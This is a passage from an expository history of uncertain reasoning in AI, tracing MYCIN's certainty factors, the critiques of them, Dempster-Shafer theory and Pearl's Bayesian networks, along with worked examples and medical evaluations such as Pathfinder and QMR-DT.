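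The specialists would not accept what followed from the numbers. One rule concerned an organism that is gram-positive (it keeps a violet stain), is round, and grows in chains. An expert might agree that such an organism has a probability of 0.7 of being a streptococcus, but be uneasy that it must then have a probability of 0.3 of being something else. He saw the three observations as evidence for streptococcus and didn't want them treated as evidence against it, even to degree 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that 0.7 was not a probability, and that a program should keep evidence for a hypothesis separate from evidence against it.

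They called their replacement a certainty factor. It runs from −1, if the evidence disproves the hypothesis, through 0, if it makes no difference, to 1, if it proves the hypothesis. It is meant to express a change in belief. For evidence in favour, the original definition was:

CF(H, E) = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

The certainty factor is the increase in probability that the evidence produces, divided by the largest increase possible. If the evidence raises the probability of streptococcus from 1% to 70%, the certainty factor is 0.69/0.99, or about 0.7. When the prior is this small, the certainty factor nearly equals the posterior, and the team used this to justify ignoring priors. In practice, experts chose certainty factors instead of calculating them from the definition, most often using 0.8 for strong associations and 0.2 for weak ones.

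To apply a rule, MYCIN finds how certain the rule's conditions are. If the laboratory is sure about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (0.8) and less sure about the chains (0.6), the program takes the lowest figure, 0.6. It multiplies this by the rule's certainty factor, which is 0.7 for the streptococcus rule, to get 0.42. The conclusion can then serve as a condition in another rule.

When two rules support the same hypothesis with certainty factors x and y, the program combines them like this:

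x + y(1 − x)

If two rules have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule covers 60% of the distance to certainty, and the second covers half of what remains. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the result never goes above 1.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first, MYCIN added up the support on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored any hypothesis that did not exceed 0.2, so one piece of evidence could outweigh all the others. Around 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence to (x + y) / (1 − m), where x and y are the positive and negative values being combined and m is the smaller of their absolute values. With the new formula, the same case gives 0.199/0.2,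 or about 0.99.

### Counting the same evidence twice

MYCIN's combining formula treats each rule as independent evidence. Suppose one rule gives infection a certainty factor of 0.5 because the patient's temperature is above 39 degrees, and another gives it 0.5 because the patient feels feverish. MYCIN combines them to 0.75, although a high temperature explains both findings. A third such rule, about sweating, raises the result to 0.875. Ten rules with certainty factors of only 0.1 each combine to 0.65. The 41-number model makes the same error with fever and chills, so giving up probability did not remove it.

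The MYCIN team saw a form of the problem in its own rules. An expert might say that any one of three signs supports a conclusion to degree 0.5. Written as a single rule, "if A or B or C", this gives the conclusion a score of 0.5 however many of the signs are present. But the programmers normally split such a rule into three, which raised the score to 0.875 for a patient with all three signs.

In 1976 the MYCIN team argued about this by electronic mail, having run into Pólya's point about background in its own rules. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, gave many of them certainty factors as small as 0.05 and relied on the program to add up the small pieces of evidence. William Clancey, a student on the project, doubted that Yu or anyone else could give a fact "a weighting that is independent of the entire context". Some combinations of findings would make a doctor stop and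 ask why the patient had received a certain drug, but the program would keep adding. Another member, Jan Aikins, reported a Stanford professor's warning that infectious disease experts on the East Coast would probably not accept Stanford's numbers.

### The blinded evaluation

Despite the theoretical problems, MYCIN prescribed well. In "Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer" (1979), Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis. They collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside experts then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it or that a computer was involved.

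The experts judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each prescriber received 80 judgments, so MYCIN led the best specialist by only two, which shows that it was about as good as the specialists rather than better. Even the top score was only 65% because the experts often disagreed with one another about treatment. The blinding is important because Yu had helped to write the rules of the program he was testing.

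The study is good evidence that an AI program could make expert-level decisions from uncertain evidence without Bayes' theorem, but weaker evidence for certainty factors. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules to increasingly coarse scales. When they allowed only 0, one third, two thirds and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The exact numbers hardly mattered, because one drug often covers many organisms, most conclusions came from a single rule, and the chains of rules were short. MYCIN's success seems to have come mainly from the knowledge in its rules.

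Builders of other expert systems copied MYCIN's certainty factors as well as its rule-based design. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, calls certainty factors the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems after MYCIN.

### Fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory

Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 to deal with words that have no sharp boundary. A man 180 centimetres tall might belong to the set of tall men to degree 0.7. The 0.7 measures how well the word "tall" fits him, not the probability that he is tall, since his height may be known exactly and only the word is vague. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees and "A or B" the higher, and MYCIN combined the conditions of its rules in the same way.

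Taking the lower of two claims' figures as the support for both being true works badly when the question is which of several things is true. Adams pointed out that if two diseases exclude each other, no evidence can make it at all likely that a patient has both. But if the evidence supports each disease to degree 0.4, this rule also gives 0.4 to the patient having both.

Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which built on work by Arthur Dempster, offered a method closer to what MYCIN's expert wanted. It lets evidence support a group of hypotheses without dividing that support among them. In the streptococcus case, 0.7 of the belief goes to streptococcus and the remaining 0.3 goes to the whole list of possible organisms, including streptococcus. Belief that the organism is something else is then 0, and the 0.3 represents ignorance.

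If two independent pieces of evidence support one organism to degrees 0.6 and 0.5, Dempster's rule combines them to give 0.8, as MYCIN's rule does. The MYCIN team later recognized parts of its own model as special cases of Dempster-Shafer theory. But the theory does not reduce how many numbers are needed, because evidence can support any group of organisms, and twenty organisms form more than a million groups.

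### The assumptions inside certainty factors

Adams showed in 1976 that MYCIN's designers had rebuilt part of probability theory, which they meant to replace. By the original definition, a certainty factor of 0.6 leaves 40% of the initial doubt about a hypothesis, and one of 0.5 leaves half. If the two factors come from independent pieces of evidence, the remaining fractions multiply, leaving 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the doubt and a combined certainty factor of 0.8. The rule for combining certainty factors, x + y(1 − x), therefore follows from probability theory and did not need to be postulated.

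The derivation requires more independence than the hospital programs assumed. The findings have to be independent among patients with the disease, among patients without it, and among all patients taken together. Two symptoms of one disease almost never meet the third condition, because the disease makes them occur in the same people.

Adams worked out how tightly this limits the numbers. Suppose 1 patient in 11 has a disease and the first finding has a certainty factor of 0.7. This finding raises the probability of the disease eightfold, to 8/11. Under the independence assumptions, a second finding multiplies that probability again, but by at most 11/8, because a probability can't exceed 1. Its certainty factor therefore can't be more than about 0.04. An expert who gave the second finding 0.5 would contradict the first rule without noticing, and MYCIN had no check for this.

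Certainty factors can also put hypotheses in the wrong order. In another of Adams's examples, evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The first gets a certainty factor of 0.5 because it rises by half of the amount possible, and the second gets 0.75 because it rises by three quarters, although it is still less probable than the first. The MYCIN team accepted that this would have been serious if the program had needed a single best diagnosis. It usually recommended treatment for a group of leading candidates, so the order within the group mattered less. Adams thought that short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses had protected MYCIN, and that the model could not do as well in many other fields.

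David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found another fault in the definition. His example in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) starts with a hypothesis at 40% and two pieces of evidence, one with a certainty factor of 0.7 and the other with −0.5. Under the definition, if the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. The order in which a doctor enters the same two facts should not change the resulting belief. MYCIN's combining formulas did not depend on order, so they could not have been computing the quantity that the definition described.

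Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and started from the properties Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted certainty factors to have. He showed that probability theory could supply numbers with all of those properties. In the version that fits MYCIN's combining rule, each certainty factor stands for a likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds in Turing's method. A ratio L that favours the hypothesis becomes a certainty factor of 1 − 1/L.

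On this reading, a certainty factor of 0.6 stands for a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 stands for a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which converts back to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The revised formula for conflicting evidence also agrees with multiplying the ratios. Turing's clerks would have done the same calculation by adding 4 decibans and 3 decibans to get 7. MYCIN used a different scale and left out the prior.

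The two readings can give very different probabilities. If an organism causes 1% of infections, a certainty factor of 0.8 means a probability of about 80% under the original definition, but about 5% when read as a likelihood ratio of 5. Heckerman concluded that anyone collecting certainty factors has to ask experts a precisely worded question. Experts who chose a number that felt right might have meant either reading.

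The likelihood-ratio reading also requires the findings to be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Eric Horvitz (1986) explain why this condition usually fails. Suppose there are three urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls, one with only white balls and one with only black. Someone hands you one of them at random, and you draw a ball, put it back, and draw again. How strongly does a black ball suggest that you have the mixed urn?

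A black ball on your first draw is no evidence that you have the mixed urn, because black is as probable from that urn as from the other two taken together. If you have already drawn a white ball, a black one proves that you have the mixed urn. So the rule "if black, then mixed urn" needs a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The same problem arises whenever there are more than two rival hypotheses and several findings to combine, and MYCIN had to choose among many bacteria.

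Builders of expert systems liked rules because they could add one without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz accept that this is safe in deduction, where a valid rule stays valid whatever else the system contains. But new information can change how much weight an uncertain rule should get. This is Pólya's distinction between demonstrative and plausible reasoning, and MYCIN's designers had made the unstated assumption that a property of demonstrative reasoning also held for plausible reasoning. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* finds the same assumption in INTERNIST-1, another influential medical program.

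### Cheeseman's defence of probability

These criticisms showed that certainty factors were no improvement on probability, but not where a machine could get its probabilities. Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) addressed that question and made the broadest claim of the period, that AI needed no other method for reasoning under uncertainty.

Cheeseman blamed most of the objections on the idea that a probability has to be a frequency. If it does, a patient with a combination of symptoms nobody has seen before has no probability of infection. Like Jaynes, he treated a probability as a degree of belief given particular evidence. On that view, McCarthy and Hayes's caller can give a rough probability to a missing page without having counted telephone books. Cheeseman also thought that the attempts to put "normally" into logic forced a probabilistic idea into the wrong form. He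 thought the rule "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be "most birds fly", which a program can weigh along with other information about the bird.

He answered MYCIN's uneasy expert by pointing to the prior. Suppose streptococcus has a prior of 1% and the evidence raises it to 70%. The combined probability of all other organisms then falls from 99% to 30%, so the remaining 30% isn't evidence against streptococcus. This reply seems completely right, and it removes the main reason Shortliffe and Buchanan gave for not treating 0.7 as a probability.

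Shafer's supporters objected that a single number cannot distinguish ignorance from knowledge. Cheeseman imagines a box that prints digits. Before it prints anything, you assign a probability of 0.1 to the next digit being a 7. After 10,000 digits, with each appearing equally often and in no visible order, you still assign 0.1. But you now expect further digits to change your estimate much less, and a probability distribution over the estimate can express that. If you have to bet now, 0.1 is all you need in both cases. The distribution matters only if you could wait and collect more evidence.

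Cheeseman is less convincing on the two million numbers. He rightly says that too little data is a problem for every method. His remedy is to choose the distribution that assumes nothing beyond what is known, a principle called maximum entropy. When nothing is known about how two findings interact, this usually means treating them as conditionally independent. If the predictions then turn out wrong, the error reveals a connection that somebody can add to the model. This is sensible when the connections are unknown, but a doctor often knows some of them, such as that chills come with fever, and each such fact complicates the calculation. Cheeseman did not show how to keep the calculation manageable with hundreds of findings.

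He also thought that people are poor at estimating probabilities and that programs should learn from data instead of copying experts' numbers. The Leeds comparison of counted cases with doctors' estimates supports him. But Gorry's concern remains, because a table of counts doesn't explain how a disease develops.

In the year Cheeseman's paper appeared, advocates of probability held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Simon Parsons writes in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* that they organized it because they felt the rest of the field was not giving their views a fair hearing. The mainstream view was still that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic problems. Shortliffe later set out the limits of his own method with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommends the belief network, another name for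 the Bayesian network, as a promising way to build expert systems.

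## How Bayesian networks answered the objections

In the early 1980s Judea Pearl, at UCLA, worked on models between the full joint distribution and the simple model that treats all findings as independent. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he complained that many AI researchers had accepted the "myth" that a respectable program for inexact reasoning must "distort, modify or ignore" parts of probability theory. By 1988 he and others had a practical alternative, the Bayesian network.

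Pearl started from research on reading rather than from medical diagnosis. In the late 1970s he read a paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart on how children understand text. Readers use words to understand a sentence, and they use the sentence's meaning to recognize a smudged word. Pearl wondered whether many simple processors could do the same if each communicated only with its neighbours, and he tried the idea on the simplest structure he could think of, a tree. Pearl's 1997 overview, *Bayesian Networks*, also traces the method to reading. It adds that expert systems of the early 1980s lacked a way to coordinate reasoning from causes to effects with reasoning from effects to causes.

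### A small table for each variable

The best-known example comes from a 1983 paper by Jin Kim and Pearl, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say she hears a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he gets ready to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. On the way, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away, and a burglary now seems less likely.

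The story has five variables, each either true or false. To build a Bayesian network, draw an arrow to each variable from its direct causes, its "parents":

Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake → Radio report

Alarm → Phone call

The arrows must not form a cycle. Each variable also needs a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values.

To see what this saves, start with a rule that holds for any joint distribution. Put the variables in some order, and multiply together the probability of each one given all the earlier ones. With initials for the variables (C is the phone call), that gives:

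P(B, E, A, R, C) = P(B) × P(E | B) × P(A | B, E) × P(R | B, E, A) × P(C | B, E, A, R)

This version needs as many numbers as the full table. But burglaries don't cause earthquakes, the radio station knows nothing about Holmes's house, and the neighbour responds only to the alarm. So most of the conditions can go:

P(B, E, A, R, C) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(R | E) × P(C | A)

| Variable | Parents | Numbers without the graph | Numbers with the graph |
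|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 | 1 |
| Earthquake | none | 2 | 1 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 4 | 4 |
| Radio report | Earthquake | 8 | 2 |
| Phone call | Alarm | 16 | 2 |
| Total | | 31 | 10 |

In general, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The reduction in numbers needed grows quickly with the number of variables. For one disease and 20 findings, the full table takes over two million numbers, but a network needs at most 161 if each finding depends only on the disease and at most two other findings.

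A network can also correct one false assumption of independence and keep the others. An arrow between fever and chills adds only two numbers to the simple model's 41. If 95% of people with a fever have chills, whether or not they have the infection, finding chills in a patient with a fever leaves the probability of infection at 25%, the same as for fever alone.

Every missing arrow is a claim about the world that an expert can check. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that the graph has no arrow from burglary to phone call because a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. That would be false if Holmes suspected his neighbour of being the burglar. They also imagine Holmes realizing that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on this neighbour a year ago. The new variable "April fools" needs an arrow to "Phone call", but only the table for the phone call has to change, which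 recovers much of the convenience of rules.

The tables can't contradict one another either. Pearl, in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (1986), explains why consistency is harder to guarantee than it looks. An expert might say of three variables that A always agrees with B, B always agrees with C, and A never agrees with C. Each statement is possible alone, but no joint distribution satisfies all three. Adams had found the same kind of hidden contradiction in MYCIN's certainty factors. In a Bayesian network, any numbers between 0 and 1 produce a consistent distribution, as long as each row of a table adds up to 1.

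Pearl thought that people find it hard to put a number on how strongly two things are related, but easy to say whether they are related at all. This is close to Pólya's view that probability applies to plausible reasoning only qualitatively. An expert can draw the network's graph before anyone has any numbers, and the independence it expresses still holds if the numbers are later estimated carelessly. The network needs numbers before it can give an answer, so Pearl had not refuted McCarthy and Hayes's complaint that people do not have them. But he had greatly reduced how many are needed and limited them to kinds that people estimate more reliably, such as the chance that a disease causes a symptom.

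The direction of the arrows affects how many a network needs. Pearl's example is a detector that goes off if any of several coins lands heads. If the arrows run from the coins to the detector, the coins need no arrows between them. If they run from the detector to the coins, every coin must also connect to every other, because when the detector has gone off and nine of ten coins show tails, the tenth must be heads. Arrows that run from cause to effect usually give a graph with fewer connections, and Pearl suggested that this is why people tend to agree about which things are directly related.

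A variable with many parents is still a problem, because a finding with 20 possible causes needs a table of 2^20 rows. The usual solution is a "noisy OR", in which each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others. If one disease produces a fever 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, a patient with both has no fever with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of fever is 80%. Twenty causes need only 20 numbers. MYCIN's rule for combining certainty factors uses the same arithmetic, but the noisy OR applies it from causes to an effect, where assuming independence is much easier to defend.

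### Reading independence off the graph

Two variables can be related without an arrow between them. The phone call is evidence of a burglary, for example, although the graph connects them only through the alarm. Whether one variable tells you anything about another depends on the paths between them and on what you already know. Two arrows can meet at a middle variable in three ways:

| Pattern | Example | If you don't know the middle variable | If you know it |
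|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Burglary → Alarm → Phone call | dependent | independent |
| Common cause | Alarm ← Earthquake → Radio report | dependent | independent |
| Common effect | Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake | independent | dependent |

In a chain, the phone call makes a burglary more likely, but adds nothing for someone who has already checked the alarm. With a common cause, the radio report makes the alarm more likely, but only because it suggests an earthquake. With a common effect, burglaries and earthquakes are independent until you learn that the alarm has sounded, and then each becomes an alternative explanation for it. Learning about a consequence of the alarm, such as the phone call, has a similar effect.

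The general rule, which Pearl called d-separation, applies these patterns to whole paths. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or common cause whose middle variable you know, or a common effect when you know neither it nor any of its consequences. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what you know. Thomas Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks* (1988), proved that the rule is sound, meaning that any independence it finds in the graph holds. Particular probabilities can create further independence that the graph does not show.

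The 1997 overview gives an example in which two paths connect rain and a sprinkler. The season affects both the chance of rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. If you know nothing else, seeing the sprinkler on suggests a dry season and so makes rain less likely. If you already know the season, seeing the sprinkler on doesn't change the probability of rain. But if you then see somebody slip, rain and the sprinkler become linked through the wet pavement, and the sprinkler makes rain less likely again because it accounts for the slip. Pearl's objection to Pólya's fundamental pattern rested on the same effect, and the graph shows where it can arise before anyone has assigned probabilities.

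### The burglar alarm in numbers

Suppose that on any given night a burglary has a probability of 1% and an earthquake 2%, that they are independent, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. In 10,000 nights you would expect the following:

| | Nights | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | sounds |
| Burglary only | 98 | sounds |
| Earthquake only | 198 | sounds |
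| Neither | 9,702 | silent |

The alarm sounds on 298 nights, and 100 of them have a burglary, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 34%. Holmes then learns for certain that there was an earthquake. That leaves 200 nights, two of which have a burglary, so the probability returns to 1%. Kim and Pearl say that the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

A program that passes certainty along one rule at a time cannot reproduce this. Heckerman interpreted a rule's certainty factor in terms of a likelihood ratio. For the rule "if alarm, then burglary", that ratio is 100% to 2%, or 50, before the radio report, which gives a certainty factor of 0.98. After the report, the alarm is certain with or without a burglary, so the ratio is 1 and the certainty factor is 0. Heckerman and Horvitz used the story to show that no fixed certainty factor can be right for this rule.

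An added rule, "if earthquake, then no burglary", would be wrong whenever Holmes has heard nothing about the alarm, because an earthquake alone is no evidence against a burglary. Writing a separate rule for every combination of evidence would work, but the number of combinations grows as fast as the full joint distribution.

Rules that run in both directions do even worse. Suppose an earthquake makes the alarm credible under one rule, and the alarm makes a burglary credible under another. An earthquake report then makes a burglary *more* credible, because the second rule doesn't depend on why the alarm became credible. MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis, which avoided this mistake but left it with no general way to predict effects from causes. The network doesn't have this difficulty, because the table at "Alarm" covers both causes together.

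### Passing messages on a tree

A correct set of tables is little use if the computer must add up millions of combinations to answer a question. In a 1982 paper, Pearl showed how to avoid this sum when the network is a tree, in which no variable has more than one parent. Each variable has its own processor, which exchanges messages with its neighbours until the probabilities stop changing.

The danger is circular reasoning. A stronger belief in a disease makes a fever more credible, and a more credible fever strengthens the belief in the disease. If two processors simply sent each other their latest beliefs, they could keep raising them without any new evidence. Pearl prevented this by leaving out of each message to a neighbour whatever had come from that neighbour. To do this, he stored the support that reaches a variable through its parent separately from the support that reaches it through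 its children. The variable's probability is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of its possible values add up to 1.

His 1986 paper illustrates this with a murder trial. One of three suspects is the killer, and the police have found fingerprints on the weapon. There is an 80% probability that the killer was the last person to hold it, and a 10% probability for each of the other two suspects. A laboratory reports how well the prints match each suspect, as likelihoods of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Suppose the testimony heard so far puts the suspects' probabilities of being the killer at 60%, 30% and 10%.

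| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer, from testimony | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Last holder, from testimony | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Last holder, with the fingerprints | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Message from last holder up to killer | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Killer, with the fingerprints | 66% | 27% | 8% |

The second row is the downward message. For suspect 1, it is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.52. Multiplying that row by the laboratory's likelihoods and rescaling gives the third row. The upward message is the probability of the laboratory's report if each suspect in turn were the killer. For suspect 1, it is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75. Multiplying this message by the testimony and rescaling gives the last row. The fingerprints affect the probabilities of who held the weapon last more than those of who the killer is, as they should, since the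 killer may have passed the weapon on.

The 66% now includes the laboratory's report. If the program sent that figure back down as new information, it would count the fingerprints twice, and suspect 1's chance of being the last holder would rise from 61% to 64%. Pearl's algorithm removes the laboratory's contribution before sending the message. The downward message is then unchanged, and the exchange stops.

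The work at each variable depends only on its own values and its neighbours. A variable with three possible values and two children needs 21 stored numbers and 30 multiplications per update, according to the formulas in the 1982 paper. If processors handle the variables at the same time, the whole update takes time proportional to the length of the longest path through the tree.

Kim and Pearl extended the method to networks like the one for Mr. Holmes, in which a variable can have several parents but no two variables are connected by more than one path. Pearl coined the name "Bayesian network" in 1985, in *Bayesian Networks: A Model of Self-Activated Memory for Evidential Reasoning*. In *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, he later adapted the messages to find the single best explanation of all the evidence, such as "an earthquake and no burglary", in time proportional to the size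 of the network.

### Loops and junction trees

The pavement example breaks the condition, because the season affects the pavement through both the rain and the sprinkler. Pearl's algorithm would treat those two routes as independent, which is the same kind of mistake MYCIN made with a high temperature and a feverish patient. One of his remedies was to cut the loop by assuming a season, run the tree algorithm once for each of the four seasons, and average the answers, weighting each by how probable its season is given the evidence. This works well for one loop, but if ten four-valued variables need the same treatment, it takes more than a million runs.

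Two statisticians, Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter, published a more popular solution in 1988. Their method turns any network into a tree of clusters, now usually called a junction tree:

1. Link any two parents that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows. In the pavement example, this links rain and sprinkler.
2. Wherever four or more variables form a ring with no shortcut across it, add a link. The pavement network needs none, because the link between rain and sprinkler already crosses its ring.
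3. Collect the variables into clusters in which every variable has a link to every other.
4. Arrange the clusters in a tree, so that a variable in two clusters also appears in every cluster between them.

For the pavement, the result is:

{season, rain, sprinkler} — {rain, sprinkler, wet} — {wet, slippery}

Each cluster has a table covering every combination of its variables' values. Neighbouring clusters exchange messages about the variables they share, first towards a chosen cluster and then back out. Every table then gives exact probabilities. The loop no longer causes double counting, because the message between the first two clusters describes rain and the sprinkler jointly.

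The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with no cluster larger than five needs at most 3,200 table entries, whereas the full joint distribution has about 10^30. But a single cluster of 40 variables needs about a trillion. Dense connections can therefore make a network impractical to compute with, even if it has far fewer variables than a sparse network that is easy to handle.

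### Why the hardness proofs did not stop people

Gregory Cooper, who had tested MYCIN's certainty factors with Clancey, proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of difficult problems, such as scheduling and logic puzzles. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

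The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a variable that is true with probability 1/2. Each clue becomes a variable that is true exactly when the unknowns satisfy the clue, and a final variable is true when every clue is satisfied. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can compute that probability can tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

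Settling for approximate answers does not remove the problem. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby studied the task of estimating a conditional probability (the probability of one variable given the observed value of another) with an absolute error below 1/2. This is a weak requirement, since always answering 0.5 already keeps the error to at most 1/2. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee this accuracy on every network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size), unless P = NP. No polynomial-time randomized algorithm can achieve it with a probability of success above 1/2 either, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

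These theorems concern the worst possible network. A network that an expert draws from knowledge of causes usually has few arrows and does not encode a logic puzzle. Pearl notes in his overview that a programmer can estimate how much computation an exact method needs before running it. If it needs too much, the programmer can use an approximation.

The simplest way to approximate a probability is to sample. For the alarm, a program can simulate 10,000 nights, discard those on which the alarm is silent, and count the burglaries among the about 298 that remain. When there is no observed evidence, sampling quickly estimates any probability in any network to within a small absolute error. Rare evidence makes this method inefficient because the program discards nearly all its simulations.

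In 1987 Pearl proposed a method that wastes no samples. It keeps the observed variables fixed and repeatedly redraws each of the others, using the current values of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Those neighbours are enough, because once their values are known, the rest of the network adds no information about the variable. The method can be slow when some links are almost certain. If the alarm is sounding and the current sample has a burglary but no earthquake, the method cannot remove the burglary until it has drawn an earthquake as another cause, which happens about once in 50 rounds. Dagum and Luby later found a sampling algorithm that is guaranteed to run fast on networks without probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

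Variational methods replace the difficult distribution with a simpler one and adjust it to match the original as closely as possible. They are often fast, though the simpler distribution may leave out connections that matter. Pearl also suggested, as an exercise in his 1988 book, running the tree messages on a network with loops to see how far off the answers were. The theory did not guarantee that this would work, but it often does, and engineers now use the method to correct errors in satellite communications.

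### Tests in medicine

A consistent theory does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses. At the early workshops on uncertainty in AI, some researchers argued that the choice of method made little difference in large, realistic systems. Heckerman had reason to doubt this because of his work on Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from biopsies. Its first version used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory. The team switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling their expert, Bharat Nathwani, who ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

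Heckerman, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), turned this accident into an experiment. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. He compared three ways of combining the same probabilities from Nathwani:

- "Simple Bayes", like the Leeds program, assumes that the features are independent given each disease.
- The "odds-likelihood" method also assumes that they are independent given the absence of each disease, and closely resembles MYCIN's certainty factors.
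- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method was the team's original one.

Heckerman randomly picked 26 cases, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist examined each biopsy and entered the features. Nathwani saw only those features and gave his own probability for every disease. He then rated the three methods' answers, unlabeled and in random order, from 0 to 10. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the features confused Nathwani and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

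The ratings do not show whether a mistake would hurt anyone, so Heckerman also measured the harm. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can cut the chance of a cure from 90% to below 20%, whereas mistaking a harmless condition for cat-scratch disease means the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. Nathwani judged how bad each mistake would be if he were the patient, and Heckerman expressed the answers in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

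| Method | Average rating | Cases matching the best diagnosis | Average harm from misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 micromorts |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 micromorts |

The "best diagnosis" is the one that would do least harm according to Nathwani's own probabilities. Compared with simple Bayes, the naive Dempster-Shafer method exposed a patient to an additional risk equivalent to about a 1% chance of death, so the choice of method can matter a great deal. But the result is weak evidence against Dempster-Shafer theory itself. The people who designed this version knew little about the subject, as Heckerman admits, and their method ignored evidence against a disease even when a feature ruled it out completely.

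The comparison with the odds-likelihood method is more informative about MYCIN. Nathwani preferred simple Bayes, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance (the significance level was 0.07). The two methods did equally little harm. As in Clancey and Cooper's test of MYCIN, different numbers often led to the same decision.

None of the three methods was a network with dependencies between the findings, so the experiment favoured probability without testing Pearl's main contribution. Some of the results did suggest that such a network could help. In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood answer, which Heckerman attributed to simple Bayes counting related features as separate evidence and so producing overconfident probabilities.

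Heckerman and Nathwani tested that directly in a study published in 1992. They compared a version of Pathfinder that treated the features as independent with a Bayesian network that represented their dependencies. The network was more accurate, by enough to justify the extra work of building it, and they judged it at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. But its knowledge came from Nathwani, so the study shows that a network can capture one expert's skill and gives less evidence of how it would perform in another hospital.

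Pathfinder assumed that each patient had only one disease. QMR-DT, which Michael Shwe, Blackford Middleton and colleagues described in 1991, dropped that assumption for most of internal medicine. It was a Bayesian version of QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, with about 600 diseases in one layer and about 4,000 findings in another. Arrows ran from diseases to findings, and a noisy OR at each finding kept the probability tables small. The team converted QMR's scores into probabilities and took the priors from hospital discharge statistics.

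Exact inference in QMR-DT was often impractical because the best algorithm took about twice as long for each additional positive finding, and a seriously ill patient may have dozens. The team therefore used sampling. On cases from a medical education series, the network diagnosed about as well as QMR, which used hand-tuned scores. This modest result showed that a probabilistic program could work on a scale that critics had thought out of reach. In 1999 Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan applied variational methods to the same network, using difficult published cases, most of which had too many positive findings for an exact answer.

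### From expert systems to the Turing Award

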